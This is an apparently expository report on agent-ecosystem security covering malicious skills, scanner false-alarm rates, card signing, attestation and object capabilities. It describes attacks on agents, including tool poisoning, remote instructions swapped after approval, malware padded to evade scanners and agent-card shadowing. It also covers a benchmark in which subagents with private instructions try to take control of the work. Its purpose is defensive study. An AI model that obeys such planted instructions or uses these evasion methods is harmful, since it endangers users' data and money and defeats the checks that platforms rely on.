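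From mid-February on, counts of malicious skills in ClawHub differ much less than their shares of the registry, because the registry grew more than tenfold between February and April. Two publishers accounted for 88% of the malicious skills that Zhao and colleagues confirmed. One of them had 354, the same number that Bitdefender had attributed to that account in February. A share of 20% or 1% mostly reflects how fast a few people uploaded malicious copies and how fast everyone else uploaded real skills. It doesn't measure a user's chance of installing a malicious skill, which depends on what people download. By mid-July, only 23 of the 627 malicious skills were still identifiable in the registry, all labelled malicious or suspicious.

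### Why most alarms are false

Malicious skills are rare enough that even a good scanner produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a scanner catches 95% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. Among 98,380 skills, of which 157 are malicious, it raises about 149 correct alarms and 4,911 false ones, so about 3% of its alarms are right. In general, if *p* is the share of malicious skills, *s* the share of them that the scanner catches and *f* the share of harmless skills that it flags, then

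share of alarms that are right = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

When *p* is very small, the false alarms in the second term far outnumber the correct ones. A pass from the same scanner is more informative. About eight of the roughly 93,000 skills it passed would be malicious, which lowers the risk that a skill is malicious from about 1 in 630 to 1 in 12,000. But the risk falls this much only if attackers publish without first testing their skills against the scanner. Several of these scanners are open source, so an attacker can revise a skill until it passes.

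The study by Liu and colleagues shows the same effect. They confirmed only 3.7% of the skills that their static step flagged, close to the 3% in the example, and 21% of those that behaved suspiciously in the sandbox. They estimated that at most 1.1% of the alarms from Cisco's Skill Scanner, a static tool, were correct, even if it missed nothing.

The paper also reports that 99.6% of its combined system's alarms are correct, or about 250 correct alarms for every false one. But that figure comes from a test set of 150 malicious and 150 harmless skills. In the registries, harmless skills outnumber confirmed malicious ones by about 626 to 1, and at that ratio only about 28% of the system's alarms would be correct. Human review made the final list of 157 much more reliable than that.

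Ou and colleagues ran current scanners on the 157 confirmed malicious skills and 299 harmless ones. The table applies some of the rates they measured to a registry of 98,380 skills, 157 of which are malicious.

| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged | Correct alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco Skill Scanner with a language model | 81.5% | 26.4% | 128 | 25,900 | 0.5% |
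| Tencent AI-Infra-Guard | 87.3% | 16.7% | 137 | 16,400 | 0.8% |
| SkillLite | 73.7% | 4.8% | 116 | 4,700 | 2.4% |
| SkillWard | 7.1% | 0.3% | 11 | 300 | 3.6% |

The comparison used a small language model that can run locally, so some of these tools may do better with a larger one. The projected false alarms are probably too high. Zhao and colleagues' scanner wrongly flagged roughly a quarter of the harmless skills in their test set, but on ClawHub it flagged under 4% of all skills, apparently because ordinary skills are easier to clear than the harmless examples in a benchmark. Still, someone had to check every flag, and Zhao and colleagues confirmed only a quarter of them.

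A registry that receives hundreds of skills a day cannot easily have a person read every flagged package, as a company that installs twenty a year can. If the registry blocks every flagged package, it will mostly block honest developers.

### What scanners miss

The averages also hide large differences between kinds of attack. In *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) built a test set of 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills. They found 703 of the malicious skills in circulation and generated most of the rest, keeping a generated skill only if a real coding agent carried out the harmful behaviour in a sandbox. The agent did so for 94.5% of the attacks written as code and 75.8% of those written as instructions, so instructions are less reliable for attackers too.

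The best detector made for skills caught 98.4% of the code attacks but did far worse on attacks through instructions. General tools did no better. Some scanners for ordinary software packages and filters for prompt injection caught many malicious skills only by flagging nearly everything, including, in the worst case, 3,979 of the 4,000 harmless skills. The scanners examine only the code and the filters only the instructions, and combining their verdicts did not show how the two relate.

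Zhao and colleagues describe a presentation-editing skill whose danger is visible only when its instructions and code are read together. The instructions require the agent to run a backup script after each edit, which sounds prudent, and the script uploads a file to a server, as many legitimate scripts do. Together, they send every edited presentation to a stranger. Of the seven other tools the researchers tried, two classified the skill as harmless, and three more missed the problem or gave different answers depending on the language model behind them.

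A scanner can also seem more effective than it is because the known malicious skills resemble one another. Of the 703 found in circulation, 86% used the same trick, a fake prerequisite that the agent or user had to install. VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus engines, ranked first among the detectors on these samples but near the bottom on the whole of *MalSkillBench*, where the share it caught was 66 percentage points lower. ClawHub had added VirusTotal screening after the February reports. That was a reasonable response to the campaign then under way, but it is weak evidence of how well the registry would handle a different one.

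Etteib and colleagues scanned 134,934 skills from three marketplaces for malicious ones that pass as harmless. A small model picked out the passages most likely to direct an agent, and a larger one judged them. The researchers reviewed 359 flagged skills and found that 131 were malicious, including 82 that hid their purpose. One was described as a secure password backup but uploaded the user's private keys. They report that 83% of flags were correct, but this excludes 80 tools built for security testing and 121 cases that remained in dispute. The reviewers confirmed 36% of all 359 flags.

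Cisco's scanner caught 15% of a sample of 65 of these malicious skills, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector caught 20%. The sample consisted of skills the researchers had flagged themselves, which favours their detector, but it shows that both commercial scanners can miss many live malicious skills.

### Changes after approval

Even a perfect review covers only what the reviewer saw. In April 2025, the security firm Invariant Labs described tool poisoning, in which an attacker hides instructions in a tool's description. The model reads the whole description before using the tool, while the user usually sees little more than the tool's name. The firm also described a delayed version, in which a server replaces a harmless description with a malicious one after the user has approved it. If the host does not compare the new description with the approved one, the user's approval also applies to text that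 nobody has checked.

A skill can do the same without changing its own files. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) describes a test skill that the security firm AIR published in June 2026. The skill contained no malicious code but sent agents to an outside web address for further content, which AIR could rewrite at any time. Every scanner AIR tried marked the skill safe, including those from Cisco and NVIDIA. AIR promoted the skill with an Instagram ad and says it reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. The skill collected only the user's email address. Whatever the true number of agents, the method works at any scale, because the scanners were right that the package they examined contained no malicious code.

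Palo Alto Networks found publishers already using this method for profit. Between February and May 2026, after ClawHub introduced automatic screening, the company identified five malicious skills that the registry had not blocked. One of them recommended banks, brokers and crypto exchanges. Before answering any financial question, it fetched a list of about 60 products from the publisher's server and told the agent always to use the referral links in it. The publisher could change the recommendations whenever another product offered a better commission. Another skill hid a known malware command in a file padded with 22 megabytes of filler, because many scanners skip very large files.

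### What would make approval last

Version pinning deals with part of this. The platform records a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the package it approved, and refuses to load any package with a different hash. It can do the same with tool descriptions. This stops the substitution that Invariant Labs described, but it delays security fixes until someone approves the new version. Pinning would not have stopped AIR's test, because the package never changed. To prevent that, the platform has to forbid instructions fetched from outside, or copy the outside content into the package and pin that too. A booking agent that runs on its vendor's servers is even harder to pin. The platform can pin its card, but the vendor can replace the model or instructions behind it without changing the card.

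Pinning also triggers re-review, since each new version fails the hash check. Reviewers then need to read only what changed. Liu and colleagues found a copy of a legitimate presentation skill with three added lines of instructions to run a backup script that uploads the user's files. A reader could easily miss them in the 487-line file, but a comparison with the original would show almost nothing else. A platform should also review skills again when it combines them. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *SkillProbe* that two skills can each pass an audit and still be dangerous together, for example when one sends untrusted text to another that runs commands. Software can check the 190 pairs that twenty skills form, but all the skills in ClawHub's April copy form about 2.2 billion pairs.

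A permission manifest is a list of the files, network addresses and tools that a skill needs. If the platform only displays the manifest, it is just another claim by the publisher. Connections to undocumented network addresses made up 47% of the undocumented behaviours in the 157 malicious skills. A sandbox that enforces the manifest by blocking unlisted addresses would stop these connections, even if no scanner had noticed them. Only four of the 632 weaknesses involved requests for excessive permissions, presumably because current skills already run with all the user's permissions and rarely need to ask for more. Even an enforced manifest cannot stop a skill from abusing a permission it needs for its job. The email skill would have listed the right to send email, and the presentation skill's upload might be allowed if its manifest listed the server as a backup service.

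Checks on publishers take little effort, and they are more effective than they might seem because attackers reuse accounts and text. Banning two accounts early would have kept out 88% of the malicious skills that Zhao and colleagues confirmed, and a search for the 26 shared lines would have found all 85 brand impersonations. A limit on uploads would have slowed an account that Bitdefender saw adding a malicious skill every few minutes. Popularity is a poorer guide. Over 90% of the most popular skills failed the *SkillProbe* audit, though a skill failed if any single check flagged it, so many may be carelessly written rather than malicious.

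Publisher checks can fail because they judge an account, and the account can change hands. Bitdefender linked 14 accounts to malicious skills. One dated from 2016 and had uploaded clean packages alongside the malicious ones, which Bitdefender takes as a sign that someone had hijacked it. Another account's name differed by one letter from a legitimate developer's.

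## How does an orchestrator know which agent it is dealing with?

A publisher's account is weak evidence of who wrote a skill, because accounts change hands. A remote agent provides even less evidence of its identity. When the company assistant sends a passport number to the booking agent, it has only a web address and the text returned from that address to identify the agent. The assistant can ask for progressively stronger evidence: the agent's description of itself, a signature on that description, a credential from a responsible party, and a hardware-signed report of the software that is running.

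### The agent card

Version 1.0 of the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires every A2A server to make an agent card available. The card must give the agent's name, a description, a version, the addresses that accept requests and a list of skills, each with a name, tags and a prose description. Naming the organisation behind the agent is optional, and the card has no field for the underlying model.

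An orchestrator can find cards at a fixed path on the vendor's domain, in a catalogue, or in a list that its operator wrote. The A2A Project's *Agent Discovery* explains that the client then reads the card to decide whether the agent suits the task. The protocol does not define how to decide. Ghumare points out that skills have no formal meaning in A2A, so either a language model matches agents to tasks or the operator writes a routing table. There is no standard registry either. An assistant looking for an agent to arrange the Singapore trip compares the vendors' own prose descriptions, so a vendor can improve its chances by rewriting its description without improving its agent.

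A card shows that somebody published this text at this address. The assistant can confirm which domain the card came from by also checking the site's TLS certificate, as a browser does. The specification recommends this check but does not require it. The card's contents may still be false. Ghumare describes an attack called shadowing, in which an attacker copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address that receives the requests. An assistant reading the copy would find the familiar name and skills and send the passport details to the attacker.

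### Signed cards

A publisher can sign its card with a private key, so that anyone with the matching public key can detect changes. The publisher removes the signatures field and certain fields that hold only default values, then writes the rest in a canonical form, with a fixed order of fields and no spare whitespace, and signs the result. The client prepares the card it received in the same way and checks the signature. Without the canonical form, a signature could fail just because two programs wrote the same fields in a different order.

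The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* makes signing cards optional in version 1.0. It says that clients "should" verify at least one signature before trusting a card, which in technical standards allows exceptions for good reasons. A server, however, must authenticate every request according to the requirements it declares on its card. The vendor's agent therefore has to check who the company is, while the company's assistant can accept an unsigned card and still comply with the protocol.

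In AG2, a framework for building agents, developers have to turn on card signing and card verification separately, according to AG2's *Card Signing*. Ghumare considers verification by the client the first security measure a team should add.

Verification also depends on where the client gets the public key. The signature's header identifies the key and may include a web address for downloading it. An attacker can sign a forged card with a new key and put that key's address in the header, and a client that downloads the key will find the signature valid. To prevent this, the client needs a list of keys or key addresses it already associates with known vendors. The specification permits such a list but doesn't require one.

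A signature that verifies against a key from that list proves that someone holding the vendor's key approved the card's exact text. It doesn't prove that the vendor is honest or competent, and Ghumare advises clients to decide separately whether to delegate work to that vendor. The signature covers only the card, not the agent it describes.

A platform may need to check more than one card for the same agent. A server can offer logged-in clients an extended card, whose contents can vary with the client's level of access. The specification recommends that these clients use it in place of the public card. If the company reviewed only the public card, its assistant may be choosing the booking agent based on skills that nobody reviewed.

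### Who is responsible, and what did they permit?

A signature identifies a key. To hold somebody responsible, a platform also needs to connect the key to a company or person and know what that party allowed the agent to do. Likewise, before the vendor books anything, it wants evidence that the assistant acts for the employee.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards behind most "sign in with" buttons. The scheme uses one token to identify the user, another to identify the agent, and a delegation token in which the user authorises that agent to act within stated limits. An employee could authorise the assistant to buy flights to Singapore during one week and below a certain price. An airline that supported the scheme could check the signatures, trace the request to the employee and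 refuse any request outside those limits.

SAGA, which Syros, Suri and colleagues described in 2025, adds a central service called the Provider. Users register their agents with it and set a policy for which other agents may contact each one. When one agent wants to reach another, the Provider checks the policy and, if it allows contact, supplies a one-time key. The receiving agent then issues an access token that expires after a set time or number of requests, which limits how long an attacker can exploit a stolen token. However, every user has to trust the Provider to register the right people and apply their policies.

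A2A has no delegation token of this kind, but it lets an agent ask for permission during a task. If the booking agent needs a credential or a human approval, it moves the task into a state that signals this and explains what it needs. The assistant can supply the permission, negotiate or refuse. If it is working for another agent, it can also pass the request up the chain. Ghumare stresses that the state does not itself grant permission, and that a client must not assume a credential given at one interruption covers later messages in the task.

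The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* recommends sending such credentials directly to the agent that needs them, over a secure channel outside the conversation. If agents pass a credential along in their messages, each of them can read it. When they must pass it this way, the specification recommends binding the credential to the agent that requested it, so that no other agent can use it, and encrypting it if it contains sensitive information.

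This kind of credential proves that a named party stands behind the agent and that someone authorised certain actions. Object capabilities deal with how tightly a platform can limit those actions. The credential does not show which software is using it. An attacker who breaks into the vendor's servers can use the vendor's credentials, and so can a new version of the booking agent that the company has never tested.

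### Attestation: which software is running

Attestation is signed evidence, from hardware or a trusted service, of which software is running. In hardware attestation, the processor hashes the software as it loads. It then signs a report containing this hash, called a measurement, with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A verifier checks the signature and compares the measurement with the expected value.

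Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, apply this to agents with a system called Omega. It runs many agents inside one confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts so that the cloud operator cannot read it. The agents' language model runs on a graphics chip with similar protection. A user verifies the system as follows:

1. Before the machine starts, the processor measures a small program called the trusted monitor. As further layers of software load, the system measures them and compares them with reference values in the monitor. It stops if they differ.
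2. The platform obtains and checks an attestation report from the graphics chip.
3. The user sends a nonce, a random number for one-time use. The platform returns a hardware-signed report with the nonce, a hash of the graphics chip's report and a hash of a fresh public key. The nonce shows that the report is new. The key lets the user encrypt requests so that only the attested machine can read them.
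4. When an application first runs, the platform measures the agents' code, the model, any extra weights that customise the model, and the developer's policy on what the agents may do. It stores these measurements.
5. After each task, the platform measures the user's input, the user's policy and the result. It combines them with the stored measurements in a report that the user can check.

A cloud operator would gain little by forwarding a genuine report from another machine. The report is tied to that machine's key, so the operator still could not decrypt the user's requests.

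Bodea and colleagues call the method differential attestation because each new report adds only what has changed. Attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6, the agent 1.6, and the input and output about 0.2. Attestation would therefore take about 26 seconds for a first request and well under a second for a later one if the platform reuses the earlier results.

The Omega paper measured the slowdown on WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites, using a model with 8 billion parameters. Each agent step took 7% longer on average with Omega than with ordinary virtual machines, and 36% longer than with containers, which are lighter but share an operating system. Compared with giving every agent its own confidential machine, Omega was 5 to 20% faster, and it started an agent about 181 times faster because its machine was already running.

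These figures leave out the time for attestation and some of the protection. The prototype did not yet have the hardware privilege levels meant to keep agents away from the platform's own memory, and Bodea and colleagues ran their tests without the trusted boot in the first step. They estimate from a separate measurement that the privilege levels would add at most 0.03% to the running time. Nobody has measured the full design, though it may well be almost as fast.

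They also used Tamarin, a program for proving properties of security protocols, to show that a valid report guarantees that the result came from a genuine Omega machine. The proof covers the exchange of messages and assumes that the hardware's reports are sound and that the connection to the registry, where developers store their agents and models, is secure.

A valid report would prove to the company that the booking agent is the build it approved, running with the approved model and policy. Omega assumes that a validated component behaves according to its measurement. Bodea and colleagues list attestation as the defence against a model with a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour triggered by some input. Attestation stops an operator from swapping in a tampered model after approval, but it does not detect a backdoor that was already there when the company recorded the expected hash, because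 the measurement still matches.

### Protecting the guest from its host

An agent's prompts, customised model and code may be most of what its vendor sells. If the agent runs in an ordinary sandbox on somebody else's platform, the platform's administrators control the machine and can copy all of it. This pushes vendors towards keeping their agents on their own servers.

Attested hardware can reduce this conflict because both sides can check the same machine. Omega keeps the model and its custom weights in a separate service that answers the agents' requests without giving them access to the files. The processor encrypts the memory, and the link to the graphics chip is also encrypted, so the cloud operator can't read the weights or the prompts. A booking vendor could verify the machine first and release its files only if the measured software has no function for exporting them. The company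 could also verify that the vendor's agent runs under the company's policy.

Both sides have to trust the chip manufacturers and the software that isolates the agents. Bodea and colleagues do not claim that Omega defends against physical attacks or against side channels, which leak secrets through effects such as timing. Physical attacks matter more if the company owns the machine, since its staff can open the case. Encryption also cannot stop a customer from learning about an agent by questioning it, and a model's answers may reveal parts of its prompt.

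If the vendor keeps its prompt secret, the company's own check also becomes less useful, because the company receives a hash of a text it has never read. It can confirm that the agent has the same prompt as last month, but not that the prompt is free of instructions to favour certain hotels. The two sides could appoint an outside reviewer to read the prompt in confidence and publish the approved hash. The company would then depend on the reviewer's judgement as well as on the hardware.

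### When a remote guest changes its model

The vendor can replace the model behind the booking agent even if the orchestrator has pinned the agent's card, and the card's signature and the agent's credentials will stay valid. The new model may be better or cheaper, and the vendor may see no reason to announce it. The card's version number is little help, because the vendor chooses it.

The company's earlier tests may then no longer apply, because two models from one developer can differ widely in safety. In one series of tests from *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), systems that used GLM-5.2 as the orchestrator scored 17.9 out of 100 for harm at the end of a task, while those with the older GLM-4.7 scored 34.3. A vendor could cause a similar change, with no visible sign, by switching to a cheaper model from the same family.

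Asking the agent which model it uses produces only another claim. A platform can instead send the same test requests regularly and compare the answers statistically. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) developed such a test and applied it to 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models. The answers from 11 of them differed from those of Meta's published weights.

Guest agents are harder to test this way. Gao and colleagues had the published weights for comparison, but the company has only the booking agent's earlier answers. Fares change every hour, so many answers would differ even if the agent had not changed. A dishonest vendor could also recognise the test requests and send them to the old model.

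Attestation for each response would reveal a change if the model runs on the attested machine. If the booking agent calls a model at another company, its report covers only the program that makes the call. Attestation also flags harmless updates, so somebody has to approve new measurements, as with pinned skills. If a vendor offers no attestation, the company can use the contract to require advance notice of model changes and run regular tests to catch some that the vendor fails to report.

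### What orchestrators do with identity

Evidence about identity can also influence the orchestrator in ways its operator did not intend. Mao and colleagues studied this with TrustFork, a benchmark of 1,890 tasks based on 30 attack scenarios, which include poisoned skills, injected web pages, false memories and attacks spread over several steps. In each task, an orchestrator supervises four subagents and can change files only through them. Three of the subagents serve the user, and the fourth has private instructions to ignore a risk, carry out the attack or seek control of the work.

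The researchers tested eight models as orchestrators in the OpenCode framework. They also tested four of them in OpenClaw and four in Pi, for a total of 16 systems. Of 30,240 attempted runs, 27,826 were valid, meaning the orchestrator consulted as many subagents as the task required. A language model scored the runs. On a sample of 96, it agreed with human experts 92.7% of the time about whether the risky subagent had kept control despite contrary evidence.

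When evidence from another subagent contradicted the risky advice, the orchestrators still acted on that advice in 72.0% of cases on average, with rates from 48.0% to 100% across the systems. These rates cover only runs in which a contradiction came up, which were fairly rare. Mao and colleagues list 760 runs in which a subagent kept its authority after a contradiction, less than 3% of the total, so the rates for single systems may be based on few runs. The two Kimi orchestrators had the highest rates in OpenCode, at 92% and 100%, but also the lowest scores for final harm, so an orchestrator can judge evidence poorly and still avoid damage in most tasks.

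Consulting more subagents helped only partly. In the OpenCode systems, requiring the orchestrator to get answers from all four reduced the adoption of unsafe advice from 63.8% to 33.5%. Without this requirement, the risk spread in 28.6% of tasks, and the requirement lowered that share by only five percentage points. When all four had answered and one recommended something dangerous, a safer response was available in 84.0% of tasks but determined the outcome in 25.0%. The risk spread in 13.4% of tasks when the orchestrator corrected its decision before the first action, and in 56.5% when it did so later.

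To test whether names and brands were responsible, the researchers changed the labels the orchestrator saw. Some tasks showed each subagent's true model, its tier (frontier or cheaper), or whether it belonged to the orchestrator's own model family. Others swapped the names of two models or reversed the tier or family labels. In one run, the user asked the orchestrator to free disk space with an installed cleaning tool that was malicious. The labels falsely presented an outside subagent as part of the orchestrator's family. The orchestrator assigned the cleanup to that subagent, which deleted files, while the real family member only inspected the tool. Another subagent checked the result afterward.

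| Label change | What the researchers counted | True label | Altered label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family reversed | Orchestrator obtained the risky response | 25.9% | 74.6% |
| Family reversed | Risky response governed the action | 18.1% | 25.3% |
| Models exchanged | Risky subagent received part of the work | 64.2% | 79.1% |
| Models exchanged | Orchestrator adopted its response | 56.2% | 70.8% |
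| Tier reversed | Orchestrator consulted the risky subagent first | 12.3% | 33.9% |
| Tier reversed | Risky response governed the action | 14.6% | 18.5% |

Mao and colleagues attribute these shifts to the labels, but the set of models behind the labels also varied from task to task. Each scenario has 63 tasks, one for every combination of seven label settings, three risky goals and three consultation rules. In the paired examples the paper prints, the models changed along with the label. Some effects appear in every system, which suggests that labels matter, but the near-tripling in the first row may overstate how much.

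The researchers then tried three defences, all with Minimax-M3 as the orchestrator. The first hid the subagents' identities behind neutral letters and removed model names from their replies. The second checked each subagent's provider and model against a trusted list and told the orchestrator that the identities were genuine. The third blocked every change to the files until the subagent had made a fresh, read-only check. The table shows the harm score at the end of the task, where 0 is best and 100 is worst.

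| Defence | OpenCode | OpenClaw | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6 | 16.7 | 20.6 |
| Identities hidden | 18.1 | 14.4 | 22.1 |
| Identities attested | 24.1 | 16.9 | 23.4 |
| Check before each change | 17.3 | 17.7 | 21.6 |

Mao and colleagues recommend hiding identities as the most consistent defence, because it improved 20 of 24 results (eight measures in each of three frameworks). The orchestrators noticed risks more often and revised their decisions more readily, but final harm, which matters most to a user, rose slightly in two of the three frameworks. Checking before each change improved six of the eight measures in OpenCode and Pi but only two in OpenClaw, where a safer response reached the orchestrator in 20% of tasks. It also increased the time per task in OpenCode from 153 to 341 seconds.

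Attesting identities increased final harm in all three frameworks. The 0.2-point rise in OpenClaw may be noise, but the 6.5-point rise in OpenCode is less likely to be. Mao and colleagues suggest that attestation kept the brand visible and made it more credible. The check gave the orchestrator accurate information about the provider and model, but the danger came from one subagent's private instructions, which the check did not cover.

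A platform can still use attestation without showing the result to the orchestrator's model. Ordinary software could check the booking agent's report, admit or reject the agent, and set its permissions. The model evaluating the agent's replies would then see a neutral label. TrustFork did not test this combination.

### From the program to its behaviour

An attestation that also covered the private instructions, as Omega's could, would reveal any change to them, but somebody would still have to know what those instructions lead the agent to do. A reviewer can often predict the behaviour of a short conventional program by reading its code. No reviewer can read the billions of numbers in a language model this way, and the model's actions also depend on the text it receives, so an attested booking agent that finds a good fare one day may follow an injected instruction the next.

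Attesting the policy can be more informative than attesting the agent, because the policy sets limits that hold whatever the model outputs. Bodea and colleagues tested five kinds of attack meant to make an agent misuse its tools. The attacks succeeded in 90 to 100% of attempts without a policy and in none with one, although blocking one kind depended on the user refusing to confirm the action. The researchers wrote the policies with these attacks in mind, so an unexpected attack might succeed. Blocking the harmful calls also did not fully restore the agent's usefulness. With poisoned input, the agent made the correct tool call 81% of the time under the policy, compared with 99% when nobody had tampered with its input.

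A policy also does not reveal that a booking agent's instructions tell it to prefer hotels that pay a commission. The agent can have a validly signed card, valid credentials, and attestation reports that all confirm it is running the approved instructions. Someone has to read those instructions or test the agent's choices to discover the preference. If training gave the model a hidden objective, it will not appear in the instructions.

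## How do object capabilities limit what a guest can do?

A policy that limits the booking agent usually lists which accounts may use which resources. In the object-capability model, a program can instead affect only the things it holds a reference to, and it needs no other permission to use them. The company would then control the booking agent by choosing which references to give it, regardless of who built the agent or what text it reads.

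Shapiro (2004), in *Thinking About Capabilities*, credits the term "capability" to a 1966 paper by Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn. Mark Miller and others later developed the version in which capabilities are the references in an object-oriented program. Miller's 2006 thesis, *Robust Composition*, covers it in detail.

### Access lists and references

Access rights can be drawn as a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each resource. An access list is one column, stored with the resource, and a capability list is one row, held by the program. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) argues that the two methods are not equivalent, though many people have concluded that they are because both record the same entries. According to the paper, the table is a snapshot that leaves out how the entries change and how a program refers to a resource.

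With an access list, a program refers to a file by a name that anyone can write down, and the system separately checks the account the program runs under. A capability combines the reference and the permission, so a program cannot refer to a resource it has no right to use. Access lists also need a stable set of users, so administrators write them for accounts. A platform that starts a new booking agent for each trip would probably run all of those agents under one account with the same rights. With capabilities, each agent gets its own references.

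Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, illustrate the difference with two Unix commands that both copy a file. `cp foo.txt bar.txt` gives `cp` two file names. Because `cp` has to be able to open any file the user might name, it runs with all of the user's access. With `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the user's shell opens both files and passes `cat` the open connections. `cat` needs no other access to copy the file, though current systems still let it keep the rest of the user's access.

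Miller and Shapiro also distinguish permission, which covers what a program can use directly, from authority, which includes what it can cause through others. A booking agent with no permission to use the company calendar still has authority over it if the assistant enters every meeting the agent suggests.

### Four ways to obtain a reference

In the object-capability model, objects affect each other only by sending messages along references they hold, and a message can carry further references. The programming language or operating system must prevent programs from forging references, reading another object's private state or sharing global variables that anyone can change. An object can then obtain a reference in four ways:

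- Initial conditions: the reference exists when the system starts. The company's payment software starts with a reference to the company account.
- Creation: an object that makes a new object receives the only reference to it.
- Endowment: the creator gives the new object some of its own references. The platform might start the booking agent with a reference to a fare-search tool.
- Introduction: an object that holds references to two others sends one of them a reference to the other. The assistant can introduce the booking agent to the calendar only if it can reach both.

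These rules limit what the guest can reach. Two objects are in the same group if a chain of references links them, whichever way each reference points. An introduction adds references only within a group, so the booking agent cannot reach anything outside its own group, however good its model is. The platform can check this without reading the agent's code.

The assistant is connected to almost everything, including the booking agent, so for the payment account this check gives only a "maybe". To get a firmer answer, the platform has to know how the objects on the path behave, which it can for twenty lines of ordinary code but not for a language model. It should therefore put ordinary code in front of the account and give neither the assistant nor the guest a direct reference to the account.

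The limit covers everything the guest can reach only if the platform also starts the guest itself. If the platform loads the vendor's code, it supplies every reference the new agent has. An agent already running on the vendor's servers has connections that the platform cannot see. Miller and Shapiro note that one can still give such a program limited, revocable access, but cannot take away the access it already had.

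### One payment to one airline

Suppose the employee has approved a fare of up to $1,200 with a particular airline. A small piece of ordinary software, the payment desk, holds the reference to the company account and makes an object for this one purchase:

```
make_payment_object(account, airline, limit):
    used = false
    active = true

    pay(amount, booking_number):
        if used or not active: refuse
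        if not (0 < amount <= limit): refuse
        used = true
        account.transfer(airline, amount, booking_number)
        return "paid"

    revoke():
        active = false

    return pay, revoke

pay, revoke = make_payment_object(company_account, approved_airline, 1200)
booking_agent.start(trip_details, pay)
```

The booking agent receives `pay` and nothing else that can move money. It cannot choose another payee, because the call has no field for one, and it cannot read or change the variables inside the object. The payment desk keeps `revoke`. If a hotel page or the agent's own developer adds a request to the itinerary for a deposit to another account, the request has no effect, because neither the booking agent nor the assistant holds a capability that can pay that account.

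The object sets `used` before the transfer, so a second call that arrives during the first one fails, provided that the system handles calls one at a time. If the bank rejects the transfer, the payment desk has to issue a new object, which is inconvenient but safer than paying twice. The amount check accepts only amounts within a range, because a check that only rejects amounts above the limit would let through the special value NaN ("not a number"), which is not greater than any limit. Mellafe Zuvic (2026) found this flaw in an early version of the payment filter ScopeGate, as described in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*.

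If the booking agent runs on its vendor's servers, it cannot hold a reference in the platform's memory. But the platform can send it a token bound to that agent, which a gateway accepts in place of the reference.

### Weaker copies, revocation and wrappers

Attenuation means making a weaker capability from a stronger one. If the booking agent uses a subcontractor for one leg of the trip, it can wrap `pay` in an object that rejects payments above $400 and pass on only the wrapper. The booking agent does not need the platform's approval, because the subcontractor gets no power that the booking agent lacked. Direct calls to `pay` and calls through the wrapper both reach the same `used` variable, so the two agents together can still make only one payment.

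David Redell described a way to revoke capabilities in 1974, though critics long held that this was impossible because nobody can remove a reference from the program that holds it. The owner gives the guest a forwarding object, which passes every message to the real target, and keeps a companion object that can make the forwarder drop its target. After that, the guest still holds its reference to the forwarder, but its messages no longer reach the target. Anyone to whom the guest passed the forwarder loses access at the same moment.

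In a mailing-list post, Frantz (2015) quotes Jerry Leichter's complaint that *Capability Myths Demolished* answers objections by extending the model. This seems unfair for revocation, because Miller and Shapiro build the forwarder using only functions from the 1966 design. But forwarders make auditing harder. A list of everything that holds a direct reference to the company account would include the payment desk but omit the booking agent, so an auditor has to understand what each forwarder does to find out who can spend the money.

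A simple forwarder also has a gap, which Miller and Shapiro mention in a footnote: it works only if the target never hands out a direct reference to itself. Suppose the booking agent reaches the company's travel account through a forwarder and asks for the traveller's loyalty account. If the reply contains a direct reference, switching off the forwarder leaves the loyalty account open. A fuller wrapper, often called a membrane, wraps whatever passes through it as well:

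```
wrap(x, switch):
    if x is plain data: return x

    forward(message, arguments):
        if switch is off: refuse
        result = x.call(message, wrap(each argument, switch))
        return wrap(result, switch)

    return forward
```

One switch cuts every connection that began with the original reference. The platform can add other rules in the same place, such as allowing only messages that read data, and they will apply to everything the guest obtains through the wrapper. Plain data passes through unchanged, so the switch cannot take back what the guest has already read.

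### Hardy's compiler with capabilities

The same approach resolves the case of the compiler that overwrote the billing file. The user would pass the compiler an open reference to the output file, and the compiler would write the debugging output through it. The compiler would hold a separate reference for its own statistics. A user without access to the billing file would have no reference to it, and so could not pass one to the compiler. Each reference carries its own authority, so the compiler would never have to work out whose authority it was using.

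This works only if the request itself carries the reference. Miller and colleagues contrast object capabilities with the popular key analogy, in which a person chooses a door and a key separately. If a compiler accepted a file name and tried all its keys until one opened the file, it would overwrite the billing records again.

### Six designs from 2026

Several recent systems apply these ideas to language-model agents. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents TACIT, in which the agent writes programs in Scala and the compiler rejects those that exceed their references. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) treats each agent like a process in an operating system. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) requires a signed token for each tool call. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) presents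 IntentCap, which traces every part of a request to its source. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents PORTICO, a system for withdrawing access that a coding agent no longer needs. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) limits what agents can pass to each other.

| System | What issues access | What checks it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TACIT | A code library, within an environment that people review | The compiler before the program runs, and the library during the run | The end of the block of code that received it |
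| Agent libOS | The host or another trusted issuer | The runtime, at each operation on a resource | Expiry, a use limit or revocation |
| AgentCap | A policy engine | A gateway in front of the tools | Expiry, an exhausted budget or a low trust score |
| IntentCap | A model proposes access and fixed code accepts or rejects it | The same fixed code, plus operating-system rules | Use or expiry |
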